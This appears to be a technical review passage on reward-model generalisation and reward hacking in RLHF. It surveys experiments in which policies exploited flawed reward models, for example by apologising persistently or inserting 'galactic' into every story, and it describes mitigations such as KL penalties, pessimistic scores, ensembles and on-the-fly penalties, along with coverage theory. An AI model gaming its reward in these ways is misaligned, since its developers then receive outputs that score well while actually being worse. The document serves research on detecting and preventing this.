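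Variety in the training data can help a reward model score unfamiliar policies. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scorer to separate successful from failed runs by AI agents, using the outcomes of the runs instead of human comparisons. When trained on runs from one model, it ranked a successful run by a new model above a failed one 79.5% of the time. Adding runs from a second model raised this to 83.5%, close to its 86% on familiar models. The tasks were the same throughout, so the gain came from training on more ways of attempting them.

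On benchmarks with new kinds of task, however, the scorer did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many other benchmarks it had trained on. More varied responses therefore helped close the response gap, but the prompt gap remained.

### How a comparison informs other scores

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes mathematically how information reaches responses that nobody graded. It treats every possible response to a single prompt as a point in a network with two kinds of link. A comparison links the two responses that a rater saw. A similarity link joins two responses whose scores the pretrained model already tends to move together, for instance because they mean the same thing.

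Suppose raters preferred answer A to B and answer C to D, and B and C are paraphrases. Nobody compared A with D, but the path from A through B and C to D implies that A is better. Each link adds uncertainty. If each comparison adds a variance of 3 and the similarity link between B and C adds 1, the path has a total variance of 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

Qiu and colleagues define the inference distance between two responses as the variance of the best available path between them. They judge a dataset by the average distance over all pairs of possible responses. A good set of comparisons therefore puts most responses within a few reliable links of one another, even though raters see hardly any of those responses.

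Based on this theory, they proposed collecting responses in a tree. Normally a language model writes each response to a prompt independently. In the tree method, it writes one response, returns to a point partway through, and continues differently from there. Repeating this produces responses that share their openings and branch at different points. Raters then compare responses from the same tree. Two responses with a long shared opening differ in fewer ways, so there are fewer possible explanations for the rater's choice.

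Qiu and colleagues proved that, as the dataset grows, trees can reduce the average uncertainty by a factor of up to about log n / log log n compared with independent responses, where n is the number of comparisons. This happens when responses are highly diverse and similarity links remain uncertain. When similarity links become very precise, independent responses do better, and in the other cases they studied, the two methods perform equally well. The result concerns growth rates, so it does not predict the gain for a dataset of a given size.

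The experiments tested the method on conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons per dataset. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in place of people and also judged the policies trained with PPO.

| Task | Tree-trained policy preferred | Policy trained on independent responses preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | 26% |
| School mathematics | 63% | 37% |
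| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 42% |
| Average | 65% | 35% |

Both datasets had roughly the same number of labels, so the gain did not come from more grading. Some of it may have come from more accurate labels rather than from the tree structure, because Qiu and colleagues showed GPT-4 the shared opening of each tree pair as context, to focus it on the part that differed. GPT-4 also both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the 65% measures agreement with GPT-4's preferences, which human raters might not share.

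## What happens when training favours answers nobody graded?

Training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely, and a response can score highest either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training therefore favours the reward model's overestimates. If the policy met the model's errors at random, they would do little harm, because overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. Overoptimisation is training past the point where higher scores go with better responses. Researchers also call this reward hacking, especially when the policy exploits a particular flaw in the reward model.

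Suppose 1,000 responses to a prompt all deserve a score of 0. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 990 responses that resemble graded ones, and 3 on the ten that resemble nothing people graded. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score averages about 1.6 among the 990 and about 4.6 among the ten. One of the ten unfamiliar responses gets the highest score overall about 97% of the time, though they make up 1% of the total.

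Errors are larger where there are few grades, partly because a single label can decide a score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is one point worse than another still wins 27% of their comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, the better response will almost certainly win more often, but if raters compare the two only once, there is a 27% chance that the only label favours the worse one.

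Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that this can harm a policy even when the data cover the best response well. In their example there are three possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1, and a poor one wins a comparison by chance. DPO and several related methods then put so much weight on the poor response that, with at least 10% probability, the policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best achievable reward. The opposite error occurs when a good response loses one of its few comparisons. Training then makes that response rarer, and a starting model that often gave it gets worse.

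### The gold reward experiment of 2022

Measuring when quality starts to fall would require people to grade many responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one.

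Gao and his co-authors trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways, by PPO with no KL penalty and by best-of-n sampling, which takes the response the proxy scores highest out of n. The gold model scored the results but had no further influence on training.

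As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored well on both, so the pattern is irregular on any one prompt and smooth only when averaged over many.

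### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the average gold score R. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and counted R from zero at the start:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

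With a = 1 and b = 0.25 as illustrative values, the best-of-n curve gives these results:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak is at d = a/2b, which is 2 here. Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain. The decline after the peak is slow because each further unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many samples.

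Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

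Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each additional point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so progress is slower than it looks but never reverses. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as the policy's answers move away from the proxy's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

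### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and in reinforcement learning the same a fitted proxies of every size, so the gold score peaked later and higher for larger proxies. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise the best gold score from 1.4 to 1.8.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. The extra comparisons also had to be new. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

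Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but it did not overoptimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's.

Methods without a separate reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward for DPO and related methods. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

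The gold reward is still a model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when a rater picks an answer that only looks right. The proxies also shared an architecture with the gold model, so the proxy and gold models may have made more similar errors than a reward model and a person would.

### Apologies and galactic stories

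The problem persists in larger and newer models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

Collecting comparisons in rounds, and training a new reward model for each, is one way to correct such a fault. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score, if the coefficients a and b stayed the same throughout. But each round needs new labels.

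Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a method that updates the reward model without new human grading. It uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each token. In a check on groups of 16 responses, the hidden states of normal responses had an average similarity of 0.75 with one another, and those of reward-hacking responses 0.67. The similarity between the two kinds was only 0.45, so hidden states might help a reward model tell normal responses from reward-hacking ones.

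R2M adds a small component that combines these hidden states with the reward model's representation of the text. After each policy update, it pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new comparison. It trains only the added component and the final scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra term that widens the differences between scores.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the win rate to 25.4%, so the method drew useful information from them. But the apology case was an illustration, and these benchmarks measured general quality. Because the new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, an apology that the reward model overrates could become the winning response in a pair and strengthen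 the fault.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, corrected the reward model's scores during training without changing the reward model itself. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. When the reward model's score was the only reward, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

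Their method, Dynalize, has a second language model read 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps. This model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit each time. A third model then checks every response for all the habits on the list, and the response loses half a point for each one found. A habit leaves the list when the policy stops showing it.

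| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalised policies still declined a little from their peaks, but they ended above the best result from training with the reward model alone. Language models judged both benchmarks. For counselling, the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties, though the penalties also improved the scores from two other judges.

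Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the habits they had found to the original 30,000, and trained a new policy using the repaired model. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the habits that emerged were new. The repaired reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed either set of flaws.

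Penalties have a similar limit, because the second model can describe a habit only after the policy starts to show it. Checking every response also adds to the cost of training.

### Penalising distance and stopping early

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At the same divergence, a policy trained with a strong penalty was no better than one trained without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

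*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found much the same with newer models. A judge built on Qwen3-14B supplied the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. The researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every policy showed similar reward hacking.

These failures occur partly because the KL penalty doesn't change the scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that training with the penalty still maximises a faulty reward, only over a smaller set of policies. It adds that some recent large-scale training succeeds without the penalty. Its examples are reasoning models, whose answers can often be checked by a rule, so they provide little evidence about training on a learned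 reward model.

The penalty also measures distance from the starting model, whose responses can differ from the graded ones because developers often reuse comparisons between other models' responses. The starting model may then often produce a response that is almost absent from the data, and the penalty does not discourage it. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that reward hacking can occur this way even when the divergence is small.

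Changing the reference model can make the penalty more useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model with the current policy as the point from which the penalty measures distance. In theory, two full rounds at strength β give the same policy as one round at β/2, since multiplying by e^(r/β) twice equals multiplying by e^(2r/β). In practice, gradually weakening the penalty did better than keeping it fixed, and resets did better still. The researchers attribute this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had proved reliable in the previous round.

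Early stopping only requires developers to decide when to end training, with no penalty. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, stopping at the best point would have prevented a loss of 0.32 points in counselling and 4.1 in story writing. The reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so developers have to keep checking the policy against a more trusted measure, which for open-ended tasks usually means people or a stronger model. Stopping also limits the gain, and both penalised policies later scored higher than the best that early stopping could have kept.

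### Pessimistic scores

Another approach is to lower the scores that the reward model is unsure of. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n sampling and picks the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ × u(x, y)

where u estimates the uncertainty of the score and λ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers call such scores pessimistic, because they assume that an uncertain response is probably worse than it looks.

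In the example with 1,000 equally good responses, if u is the standard deviation of the error and λ is 2, the highest-scoring unfamiliar response drops from about 4.6 to −1.4. The highest-scoring familiar one drops only from 1.6 to 0.6, so it ranks first. With λ at 1, the unfamiliar response would still rank first, at 1.6 to 1.1, so a little pessimism may not be enough.

The method depends on a good estimate of u, but nobody can observe the reward model's errors on ungraded responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) estimates u from the reward model's internal representation of a response. It compares this representation with those of the starting model's responses, and penalises reward that comes from directions in which the starting model's responses hardly vary. This catches unusual responses but would miss an ordinary-looking response that the reward model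 overrates.

Rashidinejad and Tian built pessimism into training on a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, POWER-DL, learns mostly from responses that the data cover well, and it adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs during training until those pairs no longer affect the policy. With both parts combined, its largest gains over DPO across several setups were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Pessimistic methods have formal guarantees, which depend on how well the comparisons cover good responses.

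### Ensembles of reward models

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, so models trained from different random starting points tend to give similar scores to responses like those in the training data and different scores to others.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) compares three methods that Coste and colleagues had introduced for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 2 and −1, and all three give another 0.5.

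| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0 | 0.5 |

The average favours the disputed response, while the two pessimistic rules favour the agreed one. *A Unifying Lens* shows that all three are versions of one formula, −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), which approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking.

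Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled responses. Training a policy to score well on one reward model often failed to raise its score on another trained on the same data, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Ensembles reduced the problem, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the last stage of training.

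Eisenstein and colleagues found that even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. In several cases, every reward model in an ensemble made the same kind of mistake, so the policy could exploit all of them at once.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why adding members does not solve this. Errors specific to one member cause disagreement and tend to cancel in the average, but errors that all members share stay in the average and cause no disagreement. If each member's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared, then averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Even a thousand members would leave it above 0.5. A pessimistic rule does not help with the shared half either, because the members do not disagree there.

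*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this consequence in a policy that learned to solve school mathematics problems with several models' evaluations as its reward. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but in both cases the reward kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell.

Some ensembles save computation by reusing a single network. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) has one reward model score each response under six differently worded instructions. For each instruction, it averages twelve scores, computed with different parts of the final scoring layer switched off at random. In a test with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, the gold score rose and then fell with the ordinary reward model, but rose throughout with PIRA. Using six instructions takes six times as much computation for scoring, but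 the twelve variations add only about 7% to the time. Since all the scores come from one network trained on one set of comparisons, they probably share more errors than scores from separately trained networks would. The gold score may also have kept rising with PIRA only because training ended before the peak.

### The cost of staying close

Every safeguard that limits how far the policy can move from the starting model also keeps it from good responses that the starting model rarely gave. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) calculates this limit for image generators, but the same mathematics applies to text. When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, training with a KL penalty of weight β can multiply the odds of a correct output by at most e^(1/β).

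Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in a million tries. With β = 0.2, training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of success by about 148, and the trained policy succeeds 0.015% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate is 2%. An answer that the starting model could never give remains impossible at any β. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because drawing n responses makes a rare success at most n times as likely.

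Lowering β further would raise the success rate, but it would also make mistakes more likely. If an excellent response and an overrated one are equally rare and have the same score, training makes both more likely by the same factor.

Staying near the starting model can even waste labels a developer has already bought. Rashidinejad and Tian note that when the comparisons come from other models, they may thoroughly cover some excellent responses that the starting model seldom gives. The KL penalty discourages the policy from giving these responses too, despite strong evidence that they are good.

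Pessimistic scores avoid that waste if their uncertainty estimate reflects where the graded data lies, but training on them still rejects good responses that nobody has graded. In the earlier example, suppose that one of the ten unfamiliar responses is three points better than all the others, and that the reward model scores it correctly at 3. With λ = 2 its pessimistic score is −3, well below the 0.6 of an ordinary familiar response. The reward model would have to overrate it by more than 3.6 points for it to be chosen. Enough human comparisons would reduce the uncertainty, and the response would then be chosen without being overrated.

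## How much of the answer space must the comparisons cover?

The number of labels a reward model needs can depend on how many features shape people's preferences, rather than on how many responses are possible. Suppose the score people give a response is a weighted sum of d features, such as accuracy, length and politeness. Anyone who knows the d weights can then score every possible response. If raters could say exactly how much better one response was than another, d comparisons with linearly independent feature differences would determine all the weights. Raters only pick a winner, and their choices are partly random, so the real number is higher, but it still grows with d.

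*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and two features, which we can call formality and warmth. The first response is entirely formal, the second is half formal and half warm, and the third is entirely warm. Raters see only the first two and prefer the second. If a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, warmth must have more weight than formality, so the third response scores highest although nobody has graded it. DPO can then correctly make the third response more likely while making both graded responses less likely. The inference fails if people like a mixture best, because a weighted sum cannot represent that preference.

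Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use a lemma that makes the dependence on d precise. They measure the uncertainty of a new comparison by how large the reward model's error on it could be, relative to its total error on the comparisons already collected. As comparisons accumulate, the number whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold c is at most

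(3d / log(1 + c²)) × log(1 + 1/(λ log(1 + c²)))

where λ is a small constant that stabilises the fit. With c and λ both set to 1, the limit is about 3.9d. A reward model with 4,000 features could therefore meet at most about 15,500 such comparisons, whether a prompt has a thousand possible responses or 10^901.

Xiong and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices, that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the features are known before anyone collects a label. A real reward model fits this description fairly closely, since its last layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the pretrained network. But training usually changes those numbers as well as the weights, and the numbers may leave out something that raters care about.

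The number of labels needed grows with the complexity of the reward class, the set of reward functions that training could choose from. Xiong and colleagues say that their analysis extends beyond weighted sums to other classes with a similarly simple structure. If the class contained every possible function, each response could have its own independent score. Then d would equal the number of responses, about 3.4 × 10^18 per prompt in the estimate for Llama 2, and grading one response would give no information about any other.

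### The coverage coefficient

Even when d is small, the graded responses must vary. If raters see only polite responses, the reward model cannot learn from their grades how much politeness matters. Theorists therefore also ask how well the policy that supplied the data covers the target policy, which is the one training aims for.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define the coverage coefficient as

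C = average over y sampled from π_target of π_target(y|x) / π_data(y|x)

with a further average over prompts. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. It grows when the target often gives responses that the data policy rarely gave.

Suppose the target gives a certain response half the time and the data policy gives it once in a million samples. The ratio for that response is 500,000, and it has a weight of one half in the average, so C is about 250,000. Each comparison uses two responses, so raters would see this one about once in 500,000 comparisons.

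Small differences can also compound over a long response. Suppose that at every token the data policy is equally likely to choose either of two words, while the target chooses one of them 66% of the time. The average ratio per token is about 1.1. Over 200 tokens it becomes 1.1^200, or about 2 × 10^8. The data policy therefore rarely produces the combinations of words that the target favours, even though it often chooses each of the individual words.

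The coefficient is also at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the target from the data policy, because an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average. A divergence of 10 means a coefficient of at least 22,000.

These figures treat every difference in wording as important. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a version based on features, which compares how much the features vary under the target with how much they vary in the data. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller. If the 66% preference in the example were only between synonyms whose differences raters ignored, the features would vary equally under both policies and the feature coverage would be 1, even though the largest probability ratio is 2 × 10^8.

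### Global and partial coverage

The strictest requirement is global coverage, under which the data policy must cover every policy that training could conceivably produce. One such policy always gives the data policy's rarest response, so the constant in the requirement is at least 1 divided by that response's probability. Since that probability is at most 1 divided by the number of possible responses, the constant is at least the number of possible responses.

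Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage in the worst case. Their counterexample again has three responses, but no features connect them, and the starting model produces only the first two, so raters never see the third. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two graded responses, so training can lower both by the same factor, and thereby raise the probability of the third, without changing the loss.

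A tiny error in the scores is enough to make the penalised objective minus infinity. With β = 0.1, scores that are 0.01 too low on both graded responses multiply their probabilities by e^(−0.1), so the policy gives the third response 9.5% of the time. The starting model never gave that response, so the KL divergence is infinite. Real language models give every string some probability, so their divergence stays finite, though it can still be very large.

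Methods that sample from the policy during training can correct this drift, because when the policy generates the third response, the KL penalty applies to that sample and lowers the response's probability. Song and colleagues call these methods online because the policy generates new responses during training for a reward model to score. The human comparisons stay fixed, so the collection of human labels is still offline.

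Song and colleagues proved that, for these methods, the data only need to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. Developers can bound the scores by clipping them. If no score exceeds R in absolute value, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20.

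In both guarantees, the policy falls short of the best penalised result by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the scores on responses from the starting model. For DPO, C is the global constant. For the methods that sample during training, C is the largest ratio within the permitted divergence. That ratio is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller.

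Even so, the divergence can be small when the ratio for some response is huge. Suppose the new policy gives a response 1% of the time and the starting model's probability for it was e^50 times lower. The ratio is about 5 × 10^21, but the response adds only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the divergence. The KL penalty therefore does not guarantee that C is small, so partial coverage has to be assumed separately.

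### What pessimism guarantees

The mildest requirement is that the data cover a single policy, the target itself. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a pessimistic method can manage with this. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons.
2. Keep every reward function in the class that explains the comparisons almost as well.
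3. Choose the policy whose advantage over a reference, usually the data policy, is largest under the least favourable of those functions.

The method measures a policy's advantage over the data policy because comparisons determine only differences between scores. The data policy has an advantage of zero over itself under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. As long as the true reward is among the functions kept, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the data policy, regardless of coverage.

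To come within ε of the target, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

C² × κ² × (complexity of the reward class) / ε²

Here C measures how much larger the reward model's errors can be on the target's responses than on the graded pairs. For weighted sums, the complexity is roughly d. The factor κ reflects how little a comparison reveals when the winner is almost certain. κ² is about 90 if scores can differ by up to 2, so that the better response wins at most 88% of the time, and about 23,000 if they can differ by up to 5.

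The guarantee is only relative to policies that the data cover, so the method can still reject an excellent response that nobody has graded.

The third step is also computationally hard in general, but Zhan and colleagues describe an approximation that replaces the set of reward functions with a penalty. Xiong and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for pessimistic scores, which developers can use with PPO. Song and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF, without explicit pessimism, could succeed when the data cover only the target. This is a conjecture, based on the fact that the ratios can be huge even when the divergence is small.

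### One label for a whole chain of steps

Raters usually judge complete responses, so Zhan and colleagues asked whether data that covers each step separately would be enough. They constructed processes in which the largest ratio at any step is C but the largest ratio for a complete chain of H steps is C^H. They also proved that even with good coverage of each step, a learner can be unable to find a good policy, no matter how many comparisons it has.

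For example, suppose an agent chooses option A or B in each of two steps, and the first choice does not affect the situation in the second. Let A be worth u points more than B in the first step and v points more in the second. If the data contain only the chains AB and BA, both options appear half the time in each step, so the data cover each step well. But comparing AB with BA gives only u − v, while the choice between AA and BB depends on u + v. Judging each step on its own would give u and v separately.

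Zhan and colleagues measured coverage over whole chains and proved that, for large N, the worst-case error from N comparisons is at least about √((C − 1)/N), where C is the largest ratio for a whole chain. Their pessimistic method nearly matches this limit, so no other method can do much better without further assumptions.

For ordinary text, the distinction between steps and chains mostly disappears. The state before each token includes everything written so far, so the last token and its state make up the complete response. Covering every step therefore requires covering every complete response. The distinction matters more for agents that can reach the same situation by different routes, such as two sequences of edits that produce the same file.

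Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found a more favourable case. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to maximise the total but sees only one noisy total per chain. Their pessimistic method needs about H⁴C/ε² chains, where C is now the largest ratio at any single step. They proved that the factor H⁴/ε² is unavoidable, even with two actions and fully predictable transitions. On a 200-step task, getting within 10% of the maximum total would take about 4 million × C chains, ignoring constants.

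Ren and Xie extend the result to comparisons between chains, with the same dependence on H and C. This is compatible with the finding of Zhan and colleagues that covering steps is not enough, because the two papers assume different data. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of chains, including one with only AB and BA. Ren and Xie assume that a single policy generates the data and chooses each action based only on the current state. In the two-step example, a policy that chose A half the time at each step would also produce AA and BB, and raters' comparisons would reveal u and v.

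The favorable result depends on rewards that add up across steps. If a chain succeeds only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie proved that learning can require on the order of 2^H chains, where H is the number of steps, even when the data cover each step well. For 20 steps, that is about a million chains. If the data policy picks the right option half the time at each step, only about one chain in a million succeeds, and all the failures get the same label regardless of which step went wrong. A proof has this structure because one invalid step makes it fail, as does a software task that fails after a single bad command.

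### How the KL penalty limits the problem

Coverage is easier to achieve when the target must stay close to the starting model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the penalised objective ensures this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the target's probability for any response within a factor of e^(1/β) of the starting model's.

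Wu and colleagues proved that greedy sampling is then enough. The developer fits a reward model and uses the policy that is best under its scores, without lowering the scores of uncertain responses as a precaution or raising them to encourage exploration. With fixed data, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² in Zhan and colleagues' bound. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the number of labels instead of quadrupling it.

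The price is a constant that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. For Bradley-Terry preferences, the number of comparisons that guarantees the result is

(6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × C × log(N/δ) / ε

where C measures how well the data cover the starting model, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

| β | Largest ratio to the starting model | Constant in the bound, (6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) |
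|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 8 × 10^10 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^46 |

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible actions and the equivalent of β = 1. Greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with an exploration bonus, with slightly higher accumulated losses. Kim and colleagues note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the guarantee is far too weak to use for judging whether a real dataset is large enough.

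The penalty also shrinks the coverage problem, because training no longer has to aim for a model that favours good responses the starting model almost never gave.

### Coverage can improve during training

If people keep comparing the current policy's responses, the data policy changes along with the policy. Huang and colleagues proved that, under the KL penalty, the closer a policy's penalised reward is to the best possible, the better that policy covers the target. This does not hold without the penalty. For example, if one policy always gives the best response and another always gives the second best, their rewards could be almost equal, but the coverage coefficient between them would be infinite because neither ever produces the other's response.

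The result of Huang and colleagues also contains a factor that grows like e^(2R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 5 × 10^8, so the theorem guarantees good coverage only for policies that are already extremely close to the best one.

Kim and colleagues studied how coverage changes over successive rounds of on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. They proved that if the batch is large enough, the new policy covers the target better than the previous one did. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

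In the worst case, any method restricted to responses from the starting model needs about C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R now limits the size of the policy's parameters. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, then, ignoring constants, the restricted method needs a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000.

The saving applies only after the first batch, which has to be roughly as large as C. If the starting model gives the right response once in a million samples, neither method can learn that raters like it until it has been sampled. Kim and colleagues infer that labels may be most useful early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs precision. They also prove that adding specially designed comparisons removes C from the requirement, if the developer knows the features in advance.

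These results assume that the policy depends on d known features and that every label follows the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. The constants are again large; with 100 features, the bound on the squared error after a round contains a factor of at least 28 million. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on language models, however, on-policy DPO outperformed the version trained on a fixed dataset and improved steadily from round to round.

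### The RLHF trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent the values of diverse people, withstand adversarial inputs and changes in the data, and keep the need for samples and computation manageable. It presents as a theorem that meeting strict standards of both representation and robustness requires a number of operations exponential in the dimension of the context.

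The paper estimates that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from fairly uniform groups of raters, while representing the world's population would take 10 to 100 million samples. The lower range does not fit every developer, since Meta reported 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. But a large number of comparisons does not make the raters diverse. The paper also uses the trilemma to explain sycophancy and bias towards majority views, but a lower bound on computation cannot show what caused either fault in a particular model.

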